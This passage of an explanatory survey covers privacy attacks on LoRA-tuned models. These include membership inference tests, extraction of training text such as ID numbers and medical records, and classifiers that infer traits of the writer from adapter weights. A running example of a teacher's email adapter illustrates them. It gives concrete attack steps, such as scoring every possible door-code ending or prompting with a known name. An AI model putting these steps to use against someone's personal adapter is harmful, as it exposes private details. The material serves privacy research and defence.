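| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | 0.998 | 98.6% | 0.835 | 7.7% |
| Llama-2, 7 billion | 0.999 | 99.0% | 0.840 | 17.6% |

Using an adapter cut detection by a factor of 55 on the smallest model and about 6 on the largest. People who make personal adapters today mostly use models at least as large as GPT-2 XL, so the results for the larger models are the relevant ones.

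The protection also depends on the text. The Llama-2 adapter trained on AG News had a detection rate of 46.7%, higher than the 39.4% for a GPT-2 model fully fine-tuned on the same data. The researchers didn't report results for a fully fine-tuned Llama-2 on AG News, so how much the adapter reduced the detection rate is unknown.

It isn't clear how much of the reduction comes from LoRA itself and how much from lighter training. Both methods used a learning rate of 0.0001, which is high for full fine-tuning of a seven-billion-weight model but lower than the rates people often use for adapters. So the comparison matches the data and the number of passes, but not how much each model learned.

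Two papers tested diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that switching to a rank-256 adapter lowered the AUC from 0.850 to 0.528, but the adapter was also worse at the task, with a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 13.27 compared with 12.04. *JUMP* (2026), which used a stronger test, reports that AUC rose from 0.512 to 0.675 as the adapters got larger, and that the larger adapters also predicted unseen text better. Full fine-tuning reached an AUC of 0.938.

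Adapter size may also explain why the larger models in the XSum table leaked more, since at a fixed rank a larger model gets a larger adapter. When Ran and colleagues varied model size but kept the number of trained weights about the same, the risk rose with model size only up to about one billion weights and then fell.

Emails are closer than news to what a personal adapter would be trained on. Ilić and colleagues trained adapters for three newer models on emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company. With the two larger models, of 8 and 14 billion weights, EZ-MIA had an AUC of 0.886 and 0.871, which means it usually ranked training emails above other emails. Yet it could identify few training emails with confidence, detecting only 3.3% and 3.4% of them at a false alarm rate of 1%.

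One likely reason is that emails repeat each other. People forward messages, quote them in replies and send the same announcement many times. If an unseen email quotes a training email in full, it will get a very high score, and the experiment will count that as a false alarm. Among 10,000 unseen emails, about 100 such cases are enough to push the threshold for 1% false alarms above the scores of nearly all the training emails. If so, the low detection rate is less reassuring than it looks, because in those false alarms the test would have correctly detected words the adapter had seen.

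### What a hit is worth

Suppose Marek's school wants to know which 600 of her emails she used to train the public adapter, because some of her emails discuss pupils. If the school's test performed as EZ-MIA did on the Llama-2 adapter for XSum, it would detect 17.6% of the emails she used and wrongly flag 1% of those she didn't.

If the school has narrowed the search to a folder of 1,200 emails, half of which she used for training, the test flags about 106 of the 600 training emails and 6 of the 600 others. A flagged email then has a 95% chance of being a training email (106 of 112). If the school instead tests all 60,000 emails in her account, only 1% of them are training emails. The test still flags about 106 of those, but also 594 of the 59,400 others, so a flagged email has only a 15% chance of being a training email (106 of 700).

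A hit multiplies the odds that a text was in the training data by the ratio of the detection rate to the false-alarm rate. Here that ratio is 17.6. Even with the 46.7% detection rate from AG News, a hit in the full account would be right only 32% of the time.

A stricter threshold helps somewhat. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, EZ-MIA detected 4.3% of the training texts in the XSum experiment. At those rates, it would flag about 26 training emails and 59 others in the full account, so about 30% of the flagged emails would be from the training data.

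The school learns very little from a negative result. In the folder of 1,200, an email that the test doesn't flag still has a 45% chance of being a training email, compared with 50% before the test. Marek can't use a negative result to show that she left a particular email out.

Groups of emails are much easier to judge than single ones. For a subfolder of 200 emails about one class, the school should expect about 35 hits if Marek trained on all of them and about 2 if she used none. Tests of whether a person contributed any text at all combine weak evidence in the same way.

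### Choosing the comparison texts

All these calculations depend on the false-alarm rate, which depends on the unseen texts the tester chooses. If the training texts and the unseen texts differ in topic or date, a program can tell them apart without looking at the model. Ran and colleagues point out that this undermined earlier work on pretrained models, in which researchers used texts from before and after a model's cut-off date.

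Lu and colleagues guarded against this by drawing both groups from the same dataset, then checking for differences with a classifier that saw only which words each text contained. Its AUC was between 0.485 and 0.536, where 0.5 is chance, so the words alone barely distinguished the groups. *CheckMIABench* (2026) applies the same kind of check to pretrained models, with three classifiers.

The unseen texts used to test Marek's adapter should be her own emails, from the same years and to the same sorts of people as the training emails. If she trained it on emails up to 2024 and the school compares those with emails from 2025, when she taught a different class, a high score might only reflect the names of her former pupils.

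None of these studies ran such tests on an adapter trained on one person's writing. Ran and colleagues and Ilić and colleagues used at least 8,000 training texts from many authors. Only Wen and colleagues used a number of texts closer to what one person would have, and they used the weak test. A smaller training set may leak more per text. When Ilić and colleagues increased an adapter's training set from 10,000 to 250,000 texts, the AUC fell from 0.870 to 0.724. It is not known whether this trend continues down to 600 emails.

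Short messages are also hard to test reliably. In an experiment with a fully fine-tuned GPT-2 XL and texts of varying length, the unseen texts that EZ-MIA wrongly flagged averaged 94 tokens, compared with 363 for all unseen texts. A text message may contain only ten or fifteen wrongly guessed tokens, so a couple of chance increases among them can produce a high ratio.

A tester also needs enough of the writer's unseen texts to set the threshold. Ilić and colleagues had 10,000 unseen pieces. The school could get such texts from its mail server, but a stranger who downloads the adapter usually can't and would have to guess the threshold.

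Access to the model is less of an obstacle. EZ-MIA runs each text once through the tuned model and once through the base model, and needs only the token probabilities. Lu and colleagues' test doesn't need the base model. It puts a similar text before the one being tested and measures how much this helps the model predict the tested text, which is usually little if the model trained on it. Against adapters of rank 32 and 64, the test had AUCs of 0.802 and 0.813, and detected 5.8% and 9.2% of training texts at a 1% false alarm rate. In a separate experiment on a fully fine-tuned model, a version that used only the model's written answers, without probabilities, reached an AUC of 0.914 on medical conversations.

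According to JetBrains Research's *Our Research on Membership Inference Attacks and Preventing Privacy Leaks*, few people have so far used such tests on language models outside research. One reason may be that the tester must have the text or be able to guess it. The school can test an email on its server, but a stranger who has never seen Marek's emails can do so only if the missing part is short enough to guess. Someone who knows that she once wrote "the door code is" followed by four digits could score all 10,000 possible endings and see which one the adapter gives the highest probability.

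## Attempts to extract the training text

An attacker who can't guess a text can still try to get the model to produce it. Published results for adapters range from almost no copying in 1,000 generated texts to recovering nearly every digit of an ID number. Most of the difference comes from how researchers trained the adapters and what they asked the models to produce.

Researchers have tried three ways to extract training text. In free sampling, they let the model write without a prompt and search the output for copies of the training text. In a true-opening test, they give the model the beginning of a training text and check whether it continues word for word. In a targeted test, they ask for one personal detail, such as the ID number that goes with a name. A stranger could sample freely from Marek's adapter without knowing anything about her. He would need part of one of her emails to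 run a true-opening test, and he would need to know what to ask for to run a targeted test.

### Letting the model write freely

Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, trained four sizes of GPT-2 on scientific papers published after the model's release. They compared full fine-tuning with rank-16 adapters on the attention layers, with ten passes over the data for each. They then generated 1,000 texts from each tuned model and used a plagiarism detector to check them for word-for-word copies, paraphrases and reused ideas.

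They also varied how often each training text appeared in the data, up to 20 times, while keeping the total amount of data the same. With full fine-tuning of the smallest model, the rate of paraphrased copying passed 50% when texts appeared 20 times. With LoRA, all three kinds of copying stayed near zero for every model size and every number of repetitions, even though a text that appeared 20 times in the data went through the model 200 times during training.

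A looser measure gave similar results. Wang and Li used a program that rates how close two texts are in meaning, and took a score of 0.8 as a sign of copying. Most texts from the GPT-2 adapters scored around 0.4 to 0.5 against their nearest training text. When they trained adapters for Llama 3.1 8B on conversations between patients and doctors, fewer than five generated texts passed 0.8. But the adapters for a smaller Llama model produced texts with a lower median score than the untuned model did, so things other than memorization also affect the score.

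Free sampling can easily miss rare secrets. If none of 1,000 generated texts contains a copy, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, someone who holds the adapter could generate a million texts and get about 3,000 copies. They could then use a membership test to pick out the likely copies.

The chance of seeing a secret also depends on how often the model's output mentions the subject. Suppose Marek's tuned model mentions the staff-room door code in one of every 20,000 messages, and gives the right code four times out of five when it does. A thousand unprompted samples would have about a 4% chance of revealing the code, but a stranger who types "the door code is" would probably get it on the first try.

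*Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* covers only one adapter method. *Evaluating Memorization in Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, a paper from a 2025 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, compares several. It tests an existing extraction attack on three language models and two datasets, with the training repeated three to five times. It reports lower privacy risks than with standard fine-tuning, but also finds that some design choices in these methods unexpectedly increase memorization. A good result for one kind of adapter therefore may not hold for other kinds.

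### Supplying the true opening

Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, tuned Llama-2-7B on about 3,000 sentences from medical case reports and research papers. To test whether the model would recite its training text, Savine repeated one sentence in the training data, prompted the tuned model with the first half of that sentence, and compared the output with the second half. The adapter was tiny, with 262,144 weights, because it had rank 1 and covered one attention matrix per layer.

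The outcome depended on the temperature, a setting that controls the randomness in the choice of each token. At temperatures near zero, the model almost always writes its most probable token. With 16 copies of the sentence in the training data, the model reproduced the 26-token ending exactly at a temperature of 0.1, but reproduced only about a fifth of it in one unbroken run at 0.5 and 1.0. With 32 copies, it completed the ending at all three temperatures.

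This was a single sentence, so the numbers 16 and 32 are weak evidence about other texts. But the result fits Pletenev and colleagues' finding that rank 1 is enough to memorize a few facts.

Savine scored each output by its longest unbroken match with the true ending, which can understate a leak. In one example, the training text contained "maternal nimesulide use" and the model produced "maternal use of nimesulide". The output scored only 54%, although it revealed the same patient's exposure to the same drug.

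Savine also compared adapters on different attention matrices, using a membership test instead of extraction. Query and key matrices determine which earlier positions the model draws on, while value and output matrices determine what information it takes from them. At rank 1, the test had an AUC of 0.80 for adapters on the value matrices and 0.77 for those on the output matrices, compared with 0.68 for those on the query or key matrices. All four adapters had the same number of weights. Not adapting the value and output matrices might reduce memorization, but adapting those two also tended to improve accuracy the most in Hu and colleagues' original LoRA experiments.

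With adapters on all four attention matrices, the AUC stopped rising at about rank 50. At higher ranks, the model may still go from producing recognizable traces of its training texts to reciting complete sentences. The AUC may not reflect this, because a test that already recognizes most training texts has little room to improve.

### Planted medical records

Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, measured recitation at LoRA ranks from 4 to 1,024. They mixed medical records from a research collection of 1,304 into a much larger set of medical questions and answers, including 30% of the records ten times and the rest once. After training, they prompted the model with 10 to 500 tokens from a record and compared the next 50 tokens it generated with the real ones.

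The research focused mainly on federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model on their own texts and a server combines the updates, so they don't have to pool their data. In experiments with three parties, LoRA reduced recitation of training text up to tenfold compared with full fine-tuning, with little loss of accuracy. It also reduced recitation in ordinary training on one combined dataset, which is closer to how someone makes a personal adapter.

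The table shows the results of ordinary training for Llama 3.2 3B, with adapters on all layers. A near copy is an output that scores above 0.75 on BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 1.

| Rank | Exact, record included once | Exact, included ten times | Near copy, included once | Near copy, included ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.03% | 0% | 1.3% | 2.0% |
| 16 | 0.05% | 0.3% | 1.7% | 6.2% |
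| 64 | 0.3% | 21.1% | 2.6% | 37.9% |
| 128 | 0.4% | 37.4% | 3.1% | 51.1% |
| 256 | 0.6% | 49.0% | 3.5% | 58.1% |
| 1,024 | 0.6% | 49.8% | 4.1% | 62.3% |

Higher rank and repeated records increased exact recitation mainly in combination. Exact recitation of records included once stayed below 1% at every rank, and ten copies made little difference at rank 4. At rank 64, ten copies raised it from 0.3% to 21%. Bossy and colleagues lowered the learning rate as the rank went up, so larger training steps can't explain the higher recitation at rank 64.

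The extra recitation brought little benefit. Accuracy on medical questions was 51.2% at rank 16 and 51.1% at rank 64. In a separate experiment with the same model, recitation kept rising late in training after accuracy had stopped improving.

Longer openings made recitation more likely, which affects who could carry out such an attack. Marek's colleagues may have the first 500 tokens of a long email thread, but a stranger who downloads her adapter would usually have to start from a greeting or a common phrase.

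### Ten-digit ID numbers

Segal, Elovici and Shabtai (2026), in *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility*, extracted almost all the training data from an adapter. They invented names, gave each one a ten-digit ID number, and trained the adapter for Llama-2-7B on 3,000 of these pairs, with 20 passes over the data. The adapter had rank 64 and covered all the weight matrices in the layers and the output layer. They wanted a model that had memorized its data because they were testing a defence.

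To extract an ID, the researchers entered the person's name in the format used in training and let the model write one digit at a time. On average, it got 9.79 of the ten digits right before its first mistake, while guessing would average 0.11. Every incomplete ID was short by at least one digit and the average shortfall was 0.21, so at least 79% of the IDs must have been complete.

The 3,000 numbers contain only about 100,000 bits of information (33.2 bits each). An adapter of this size has roughly 160 million weights and could store about 3,000 times as much, at 2 bits per weight. The adapter was also trained on each number 20 times at a fairly high learning rate. In Tan, Du and Feng's planted-secret experiment, adapters trained on a number only three times kept less than a fifth of its information.

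Segal and colleagues had to change how they arranged the data to get this result. For full fine-tuning, they had joined many examples into sequences of up to 2,048 tokens, a common way to save computing time called packing. When they did the same with LoRA, memorization fell so sharply that they could no longer test their defence, so they gave each name and ID its own sequence of 25 tokens.

They don't explain why packing had this effect, but one likely reason is that it reduces the number of updates. About 80 of these short records fit into one long sequence, so 3,000 records make about 37 sequences. With 64 sequences per update, as in the successful run, 20 passes over packed data would give only 20 updates, compared with about 940 for separate records.

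Packing also changes what comes before each record. In a packed sequence, an ID usually follows dozens of other people's records, but the attacker's prompt contains only one name. With separate sequences, every training example starts exactly as the attacker's prompt does. An email adapter trained on one message at a time has the same weakness, because a stranger can start a prompt with "Hi" or "Dear", as the training examples did.

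### Names and other details in ordinary tasks

In real training data, personal details are usually scattered through text about something else. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) studied details that appear only in the model's input, not in the output it learns to write. One of its datasets contained about 26,000 German hospital discharge summaries. The model learned to write the follow-up plan from each summary, with names masked in the plans.

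The researchers prompted the tuned Llama 3.2 1B model with the 50 tokens before a name, plus the name's first letter. Adapters of rank 8 and rank 64 both produced 40 correct names, with 17 distinct names at rank 8 and 23 at rank 64. When the researchers sampled 32 answers to each prompt, both adapters produced 849 correct names, with 165 distinct names at rank 8 and 199 at rank 64.

This comparison can't show much about rank because the adapters added so little to what the untuned model could already produce, so it is weak evidence against Bossy and colleagues' finding that rank matters. In the sampling test, the untuned model, which had never seen the summaries, did almost as well as the adapters, producing 815 correct names, 205 of them distinct. On a synthetic set of financial documents, tuning raised the success rate only from 10.0% to 11.3%.

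How often a name occurred in the discharge summaries was also a weak predictor, explaining less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorized them only when the researchers raised the learning rate about tenfold. A likely reason is that the training task, unlike a style adapter's, did not directly train the model to write names.

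Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, studied personal details in the responses a model learns to write. They started from real medical and legal questions on Reddit and added exchanges in which an assistant helped invented users with tasks such as emailing a doctor. The assistant's replies contained the users' personal details. The researchers fully fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, so an adapter trained on the same data would probably leak less.

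In the medical data, an attacker who knew only a user's name could get the right city within 50 guesses for 15.7% of users, the right email address for 15.9%, and the right date of birth for 0.2%. With five guesses, the rates for cities and email addresses fell to 2.5% and 4.6%. The researchers left out New York and Los Angeles because the untuned model produced them in response to nearly every prompt.

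An attacker who knows more about a user, such as their symptoms, can often do better. But examples from other people may make the attack less successful. When Furukawa and Oprea put eight public figures' names and cities before the question, the success rate for cities fell from 15.7% to 5.0%.

### When the prompt gives the answer away

A correct answer doesn't prove that the model remembered it. If Marek's email address is her name followed by the school's domain, anyone who has seen a colleague's address can work it out. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* that many reported leaks of email addresses and phone numbers come from such clues in the prompt.

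They measure the overlap between a prompt p and the correct answer s:

overlap = length of the longest string found in both p and s / length of s

Suppose the prompt contains the school's fax number, 0555 210 4471, and the correct answer is its phone number, 0555 210 4472. The first ten of the eleven digits are the same, so the overlap is 0.91. A model could get this phone number right by copying the fax number and changing the last digit.

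Luo and colleagues tested three multilingual models on web pages from their pretraining data in 32 languages. The largest model completed 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers when given the preceding 100 tokens. The average overlap was 0.90 for the email addresses it got right and 0.50 for the others. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. When the researchers excluded prompts with high overlap, success fell to almost zero in every language.

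These models were pretrained on an enormous collection of web pages, whereas a personal adapter is trained with several passes through a few hundred texts. The low rates therefore don't carry over to adapters. The objection still applies to the adapter studies, though it affects some more than others.

Clues in the prompt don't explain Segal and colleagues' result, because a made-up name contains no clue to a random ID number. They also can't explain the effect of repetition that Bossy and colleagues found. At rank 64, the model reproduced 0.3% of the records included once and 21% of those included ten times, and although the prompts may well have contained clues, this was equally true for both groups.

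Furukawa and Oprea's email result is more open to the objection. They point out that email addresses depend strongly on the person's name, so some of the 15.9% may be good guesses. The attack almost always failed on dates of birth, which are hard to guess from a name.

The objection also applies to one of Szep and colleagues' findings. They told the model it was helping with data recovery and counted any output that matched a name anywhere in the discharge summaries. The number of different names from the tuned model rose from 1,334 to 17,725, and they conclude that plain openings underestimate memorization. But the untuned model matched 17,282 names with the same request, so most of the increase must come from the model writing many common names, some of which happened to belong to people in the summaries.

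### What the base model already knew

Even a detail that nobody could guess may not come from the adapter's training data. The base model may have learned it from the web, and tuning may only have made it easier to extract. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sleeping Secrets* with names and email addresses from the Enron archive. They trained models on the addresses, then on unrelated text until the models gave fewer correct addresses when asked.

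Next, the researchers had each model guess email addresses, kept the guesses it rated most probable, and trained an adapter on those, without supplying any real addresses. With the adapters, the share of target addresses they could recover rose by 6 to 21 percentage points across six models. The method still worked when the adapter's training examples were about different people.

In one comparison, adapters raised the recovery of addresses from 42% to 63% on a model that had learned them earlier, but brought no gain on a matched model that had never seen them. The gain was much smaller when the researchers paired names and answers at random, so part of it may have come from a general pattern the model had learned, such as how a company forms its addresses.

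This makes it harder to trace a leak to its source. Suppose a stranger gets Marek's phone number from her tuned model but not from the base model. The number may have come from her emails, or the base model may have learned it from an old school web page and the adapter made it easier to extract. The adapter could expose a colleague's number in the same way, even if that number appears nowhere in Marek's emails. But Li and colleagues designed their adapters to recover addresses, and an adapter trained on school emails may have a much weaker effect.

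Testing the base model alone can't establish whether extracted text came from the tuning data, because the base model may contain information that it doesn't output when prompted directly. The safest approach is to invent the secrets, as Segal and colleagues and Furukawa and Oprea did. Furukawa and Oprea criticize earlier studies that tuned models on public collections such as the Enron emails, since the models may already have been trained on them. Savine's repeated sentence has a similar problem, because it came from published medical writing and was fairly predictable to Llama-2 even before tuning.

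### Why the results range from almost nothing to almost everything

The table sets out four of the experiments side by side.

| Study | Prompt | Adapter | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Li | None | Rank 16, GPT-2 | A copied or paraphrased passage | Near zero, even with 20 copies |
| Bossy and colleagues | 10 to 500 tokens of the record | Rank 16 or 64, Llama 3.2 3B | The next 50 tokens | 0.3% or 21% with ten copies |
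| Segal and colleagues | A name | Rank 64, Llama-2-7B | Correct digits of an ID | 9.79 out of 10 |
| Szep and colleagues | 50 tokens and a first letter | Rank 8 or 64, Llama 3.2 1B | A name | Little more than the untuned model |

The length of the answer strongly affects how often a model can reproduce it in full. If a model gets each token right 95% of the time, given that everything before it was right, it will complete a ten-digit number 60% of the time (0.95^10) but a 50-token passage only 8% of the time (0.95^50). The same degree of memorization can therefore look alarming in a test with ID numbers and fairly harmless in a test with passages. Short answers are often the ones that matter for privacy, because phone numbers, door codes and diagnoses take up only a few tokens.

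Bossy and colleagues suggest that Wang and Li found almost no copying because GPT-2 models are small. Model size may be part of the reason, but Wang and Li also found very little copying with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, although they didn't repeat any texts in that experiment. Rank seems at least as important. Bossy and colleagues' rank-16 adapter reproduced only 0.3% of the records that appeared ten times in its training data, so the two studies roughly agree at that rank.

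The number of times a model sees a text is not enough to predict whether it will reproduce it. Wang and Li's adapters saw some texts 200 times and reproduced almost nothing, while Segal and colleagues' adapter saw each ID 20 times and reproduced nearly all of them. Segal and colleagues' adapter was far larger and had much less to learn. With LoRA's usual settings for GPT-2, Wang and Li's adapters would have had between 0.6 and 5 million weights, and they were trained on sequences of 512 tokens. Segal and colleagues used roughly 160 million weights for records of at most 25 tokens, and a learning rate two and a half times as high.

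The prompts also differed. Segal and colleagues entered each name exactly as it had appeared in training, at the start of a sequence, while Wang and Li gave the model no hint of any particular text. If Segal and colleagues had sampled freely from their adapter, they would probably still have found many correct records, because the training data contained only such records. The choice between free sampling and a targeted prompt would matter much more for Marek's emails, where a private number may appear once among 600 messages about other things.

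The figures also depend on how strictly researchers define a copy, but that doesn't explain the whole range. In Bossy and colleagues' rank-16 experiment, counting near copies raised the share of records reproduced from 0.3% to 6.2%. None of these studies varied the prompt, the rank, the number of passes, the packing and the measure of copying together, so they don't show how much each contributed.

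The phone number in Marek's email signature is easier to extract than the door code she mentioned once, because the number is repeated and always follows the same closing words. To extract the door code, an attacker would have to guess the words that came before it. A long email she sent once is the least likely to come out word for word, although its names and facts may still appear in other sentences.

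## Inferring facts about the writer from weights and outputs

An insurer who wants to know whether Marek is diabetic can compare her adapter with other adapters whose training data it knows, or it can generate text with the tuned model and look for clues. It doesn't need a specific document to test, as the headmaster did with the anonymous letter, or the words leading up to the information, as the stranger did with the phone number.

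### Training a classifier on adapters

A classifier of this kind treats each adapter file as a single example. Suppose the insurer trains 2,000 adapters for Marek's base model, half on emails by people with diabetes and half on emails by people without it. It trains a program to tell the two groups apart from the weights, tests the program on adapters it held back, and then runs it on Marek's file. The insurer needs a lot of text by other people, but it doesn't need any of Marek's text or even a guess at what she wrote. It also has to do this work only once, because the same program can classify any similar adapter for that base model.

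Raw weights are an awkward input for such a program. The adapter's effect depends only on the product BA, and many pairs of matrices have the same product. Doubling every number in B and halving every number in A changes the whole file but nothing about how the model behaves. Researchers therefore often rewrite the product as a sum of r terms, called its singular value decomposition:

BA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

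In each term, v is an input pattern the adapter responds to, u is the direction it adds to the output when that pattern occurs, and the singular value σ is the strength of the effect. This form is the same for every pair with the same product, apart from signs and ties.

In *Learning on LoRAs*, Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024) show how much the choice of input matters. They trained 3,900 adapters for the image generator Stable Diffusion, each on 21 photos of one celebrity, and tried to predict five yes-or-no facts about the face, such as whether it had facial hair. A plain neural network that read the raw weights was right 72.4% of the time. Its accuracy was the same in every run, so it had probably learned only which answers were more common. A network that treats all equivalent pairs alike was right 91.3% of the time.

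### What image adapters reveal

The strongest results of this kind come from image adapters. In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) sought a way for hosting platforms to identify adapters made to produce child sexual abuse material without having to generate images from them. As a harmless stand-in, they trained 300 adapters on synthetic faces of children, youths and adults. A classifier that used only u₁, the strongest output direction in each adapted matrix, distinguished the three age groups with an average AUC of 0.993. On 957 adapters in seven categories, including faces, birds and textures, the average was 0.976.

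When Africa and colleagues tried to predict the rank, learning rate or optimizer from the same u₁ directions, the results were close to chance, so the classifier was probably detecting the subject of the images rather than a quirk of the training.

The singular values are more useful for estimating how much data someone used. In *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024) predicted the number of training images for adapters trained on one to six images. They got the exact number 69% of the time, with an average error of 0.36 images. Adapters trained on fewer images had larger singular values, which the researchers attribute to faster overfitting. For adapters trained on up to ten kinds of object, Putterman and colleagues found that singular values alone were best for predicting how many kinds there were (73.1%) but poor at predicting which ones (65.6%).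 Their best network was better at predicting which kinds were present (90.4%) but worse at predicting how many (46.8%).

In *Adapters as Data*, Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2026) studied a sample from a public collection of about 65,000 adapters, each trained to draw one synthetic face. They found directions in the weights that correspond to attributes such as sex, eyeglasses and baldness. Moving an adapter along the baldness direction gradually removed the hair from the face it drew. The method worked best for sex and eyeglasses and hardly at all for an oval face. However, the collection contains only 9,256 different faces, and the researchers split it into training and test sets by adapter instead of by face. The same face may therefore appear in both sets, which would make the predictions look more accurate than they are.

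Yao (2024), in *Risks When Sharing LoRA Fine-Tuned Diffusion Model Weights*, reconstructed people's faces from the weights of adapters trained on their photos. People who train an adapter on their own photos usually tie the face to a made-up trigger word, and without that word the model draws somebody else. Yao trained a network on adapters for 5,000 celebrities to convert the weights into a substitute for the prompt. For people the network had never seen, a face recognition program identified the right person in 99% of the resulting images, the same rate as for images made with the trigger word. Two older reconstruction methods reached about 1%. The reconstructed images show the same person but don't reproduce the original photos.

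These results show that a weight file can be enough to identify what an image adapter was trained to draw, but not that an adapter trained on Marek's emails would reveal her health. A face adapter learns from a few pictures of one face, and most of them show the attributes that researchers predict, whereas diabetes might affect only a handful of sentences in 600 emails.

### Weaker results from text adapters

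Attempts to infer facts about the training text from an adapter's weights have been much less successful. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, trained 20,000 adapters for a Llama model with three billion weights, each on a single online comment that people had labeled with one or more of 28 emotion categories. A classifier based on the singular value decomposition predicted the labels with an AUC of only 0.61, and the four other methods reached at most about 0.52. On adapters trained on celebrity photos, the same kind of classifier reached 0.90.

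Putterman and colleagues got a similar result with 2,000 text adapters. They trained each one on school science questions from sources chosen at random from 19, then tried to predict which sources had been used. The best method was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 51.6% for the plain network.

Both tasks were hard for reasons that may not apply to a personal adapter. Han and colleagues trained each adapter on one comment for one to four passes, probably no more than four updates to the weights. Putterman and colleagues' sources all contained the same sort of question, so leaving one out may have changed the adapter very little. Marek's adapter would get many more updates, from texts by one writer in one workplace. That could leave a clearer trace, but neither experiment tested it.

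### Thirty-six adapters in five subject domains

Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, tested whether an adapter reveals the subject of its training text. The study used 18 public datasets in five domains: medicine, computer code, mathematics, non-English text and creative writing. Rane trained two rank-16 adapters on each dataset, 36 in total, for a Qwen model with 0.8 billion weights. Each pair shared the same training text, about 1.5 million tokens, but differed in random starting values and the order of examples.

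Rane then described each adapter in three ways. The first used 48 statistics about the size of the weight changes, such as their singular values and their spread across layers. The second used the tuned model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, as it processed 200 neutral prompts such as "Describe your morning routine." The third used the model's answers to those prompts, including their length, most common tokens and a numerical summary of their meaning.

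Rane used a simple classifier to predict the domain of each adapter. To keep it from just recognizing a dataset, Rane left out one dataset at a time, trained the classifier on adapters from the other 17, and tested it on the two adapters from the one left out. The classifier could therefore identify an adapter trained on medical exam questions, for example, only by its similarity to adapters trained on other medical text. Rane finalized the prompts, the test and the scoring program before training any adapters.

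| What the classifier saw | Correct | 95% interval, resampling adapters | 95% interval, resampling datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight statistics | 42% (15 of 36) | 25% to 58% | 19% to 64% |
| Activations | 61% (22 of 36) | 44% to 78% | 42% to 81% |
| Outputs | 64% (23 of 36) | 50% to 78% | 42% to 86% |

Random guessing among five domains would be right 20% of the time. The intervals are wide because the study is small. Rane calculated the first set of intervals by drawing 36 predictions at random from the actual ones, with repeats allowed, and recomputing the accuracy 1,000 times. But predictions for two adapters trained on the same text tend to be right or wrong together, so the 36 predictions aren't independent. The second set accounts for this by drawing whole datasets instead, and there are only 18 of them.

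By the second calculation, the weight statistics might be no better than guessing, while the results for activations and outputs are still clearly above chance. The latter two results differ by a single adapter, which is too little to show which works better.

Rane had expected the weights to be the most informative. A likely reason they weren't is that the 48 statistics measure the strength of the changes but not their directions. Africa and colleagues' comparison on image adapters suggests that this is only part of the explanation, since singular values alone reached an AUC of 0.959 there, compared with 0.979 for u₁. Someone with both the adapter and the base model may be able to learn more than the 42% result suggests, because they can also compute the activations and generate text.

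The result for outputs matters more to someone who offers a tuned model on a website. Accuracy stayed at 64% when Rane used only the written answers, without token probabilities, and was 61% with only the summary of their meaning. The prompts didn't mention any of the five subjects, so the output classifier was inferring the subject from answers about everyday matters. On ten further adapters with other ranks (8 or 64), it was right eight times, whereas the classifier based on weight statistics labeled every rank-64 adapter as medical.

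The classifier made mistakes even though the five domains were very different. With activations, it often confused medicine with creative writing, and with outputs, it most often confused code and mathematics. Telling a teacher's emails from a school nurse's would probably be harder.

### Linking two adapters to one writer

Rane also tested whether a classifier could identify which dataset an adapter was trained on, this time with all 18 datasets in the classifier's training examples. When the two adapters for a dataset had the same training text, the classifier was right every time from weights or activations and 94% of the time from outputs, compared with 5.6% by chance. To test whether this depended on shared text, Rane trained a third adapter for each dataset on a fresh random sample. For 15 of the 18 datasets, the new sample shared little text with the old one.

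The classifier identified all 54 adapters correctly from weights and made one mistake each from activations and outputs (98% accuracy for both). These totals include the original pairs, which shared their text. Only the 18 new adapters test recognition from fresh samples, and the classifier must have identified at least 17 of them correctly from each kind of input. So an adapter seems to pick up something typical of its source as well as traces of particular passages.

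This could matter to Marek if she had uploaded a second adapter under a false name, trained on posts she wrote about her marriage. If her writing habits leave as clear a mark as Rane's datasets did, someone could compare that adapter with the one under her own name and conclude that the same person made both.

Rane's experiment doesn't show that this would work. The 18 datasets differed in subject, format and sometimes language, and it is much easier to tell poems from database queries than one teacher's emails from another's. Both samples also came from the same dataset, while Marek's emails and her posts are about different things. Each adapter was trained on 1.5 million tokens under nearly the same settings, while Marek's 600 emails, at 100 tokens each, come to 60,000.

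The classifier also had to choose one of 18 datasets, and the correct answer was always among them. Someone searching a public hub would mostly find adapters by strangers, so they would need a test that can return "none of these". If such a test wrongly matched 1% of strangers, a search through 10,000 anonymous adapters would produce about 100 false matches and at most one or two real ones. Rane's study doesn't measure that error rate.

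### Counting what the model writes about

Someone without a classifier can have the tuned model write many texts and count how often a subject appears. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) tested this on conversations between patients and doctors in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*. They made training sets of 6,500 conversations in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients were female, and trained rank-128 adapters on them for five passes. They had each tuned model write 2,000 texts from each of three openings, such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question." GPT-4o labeled the patient's sex in each text, and they used the share of female patients as their estimate of the share in the training set.

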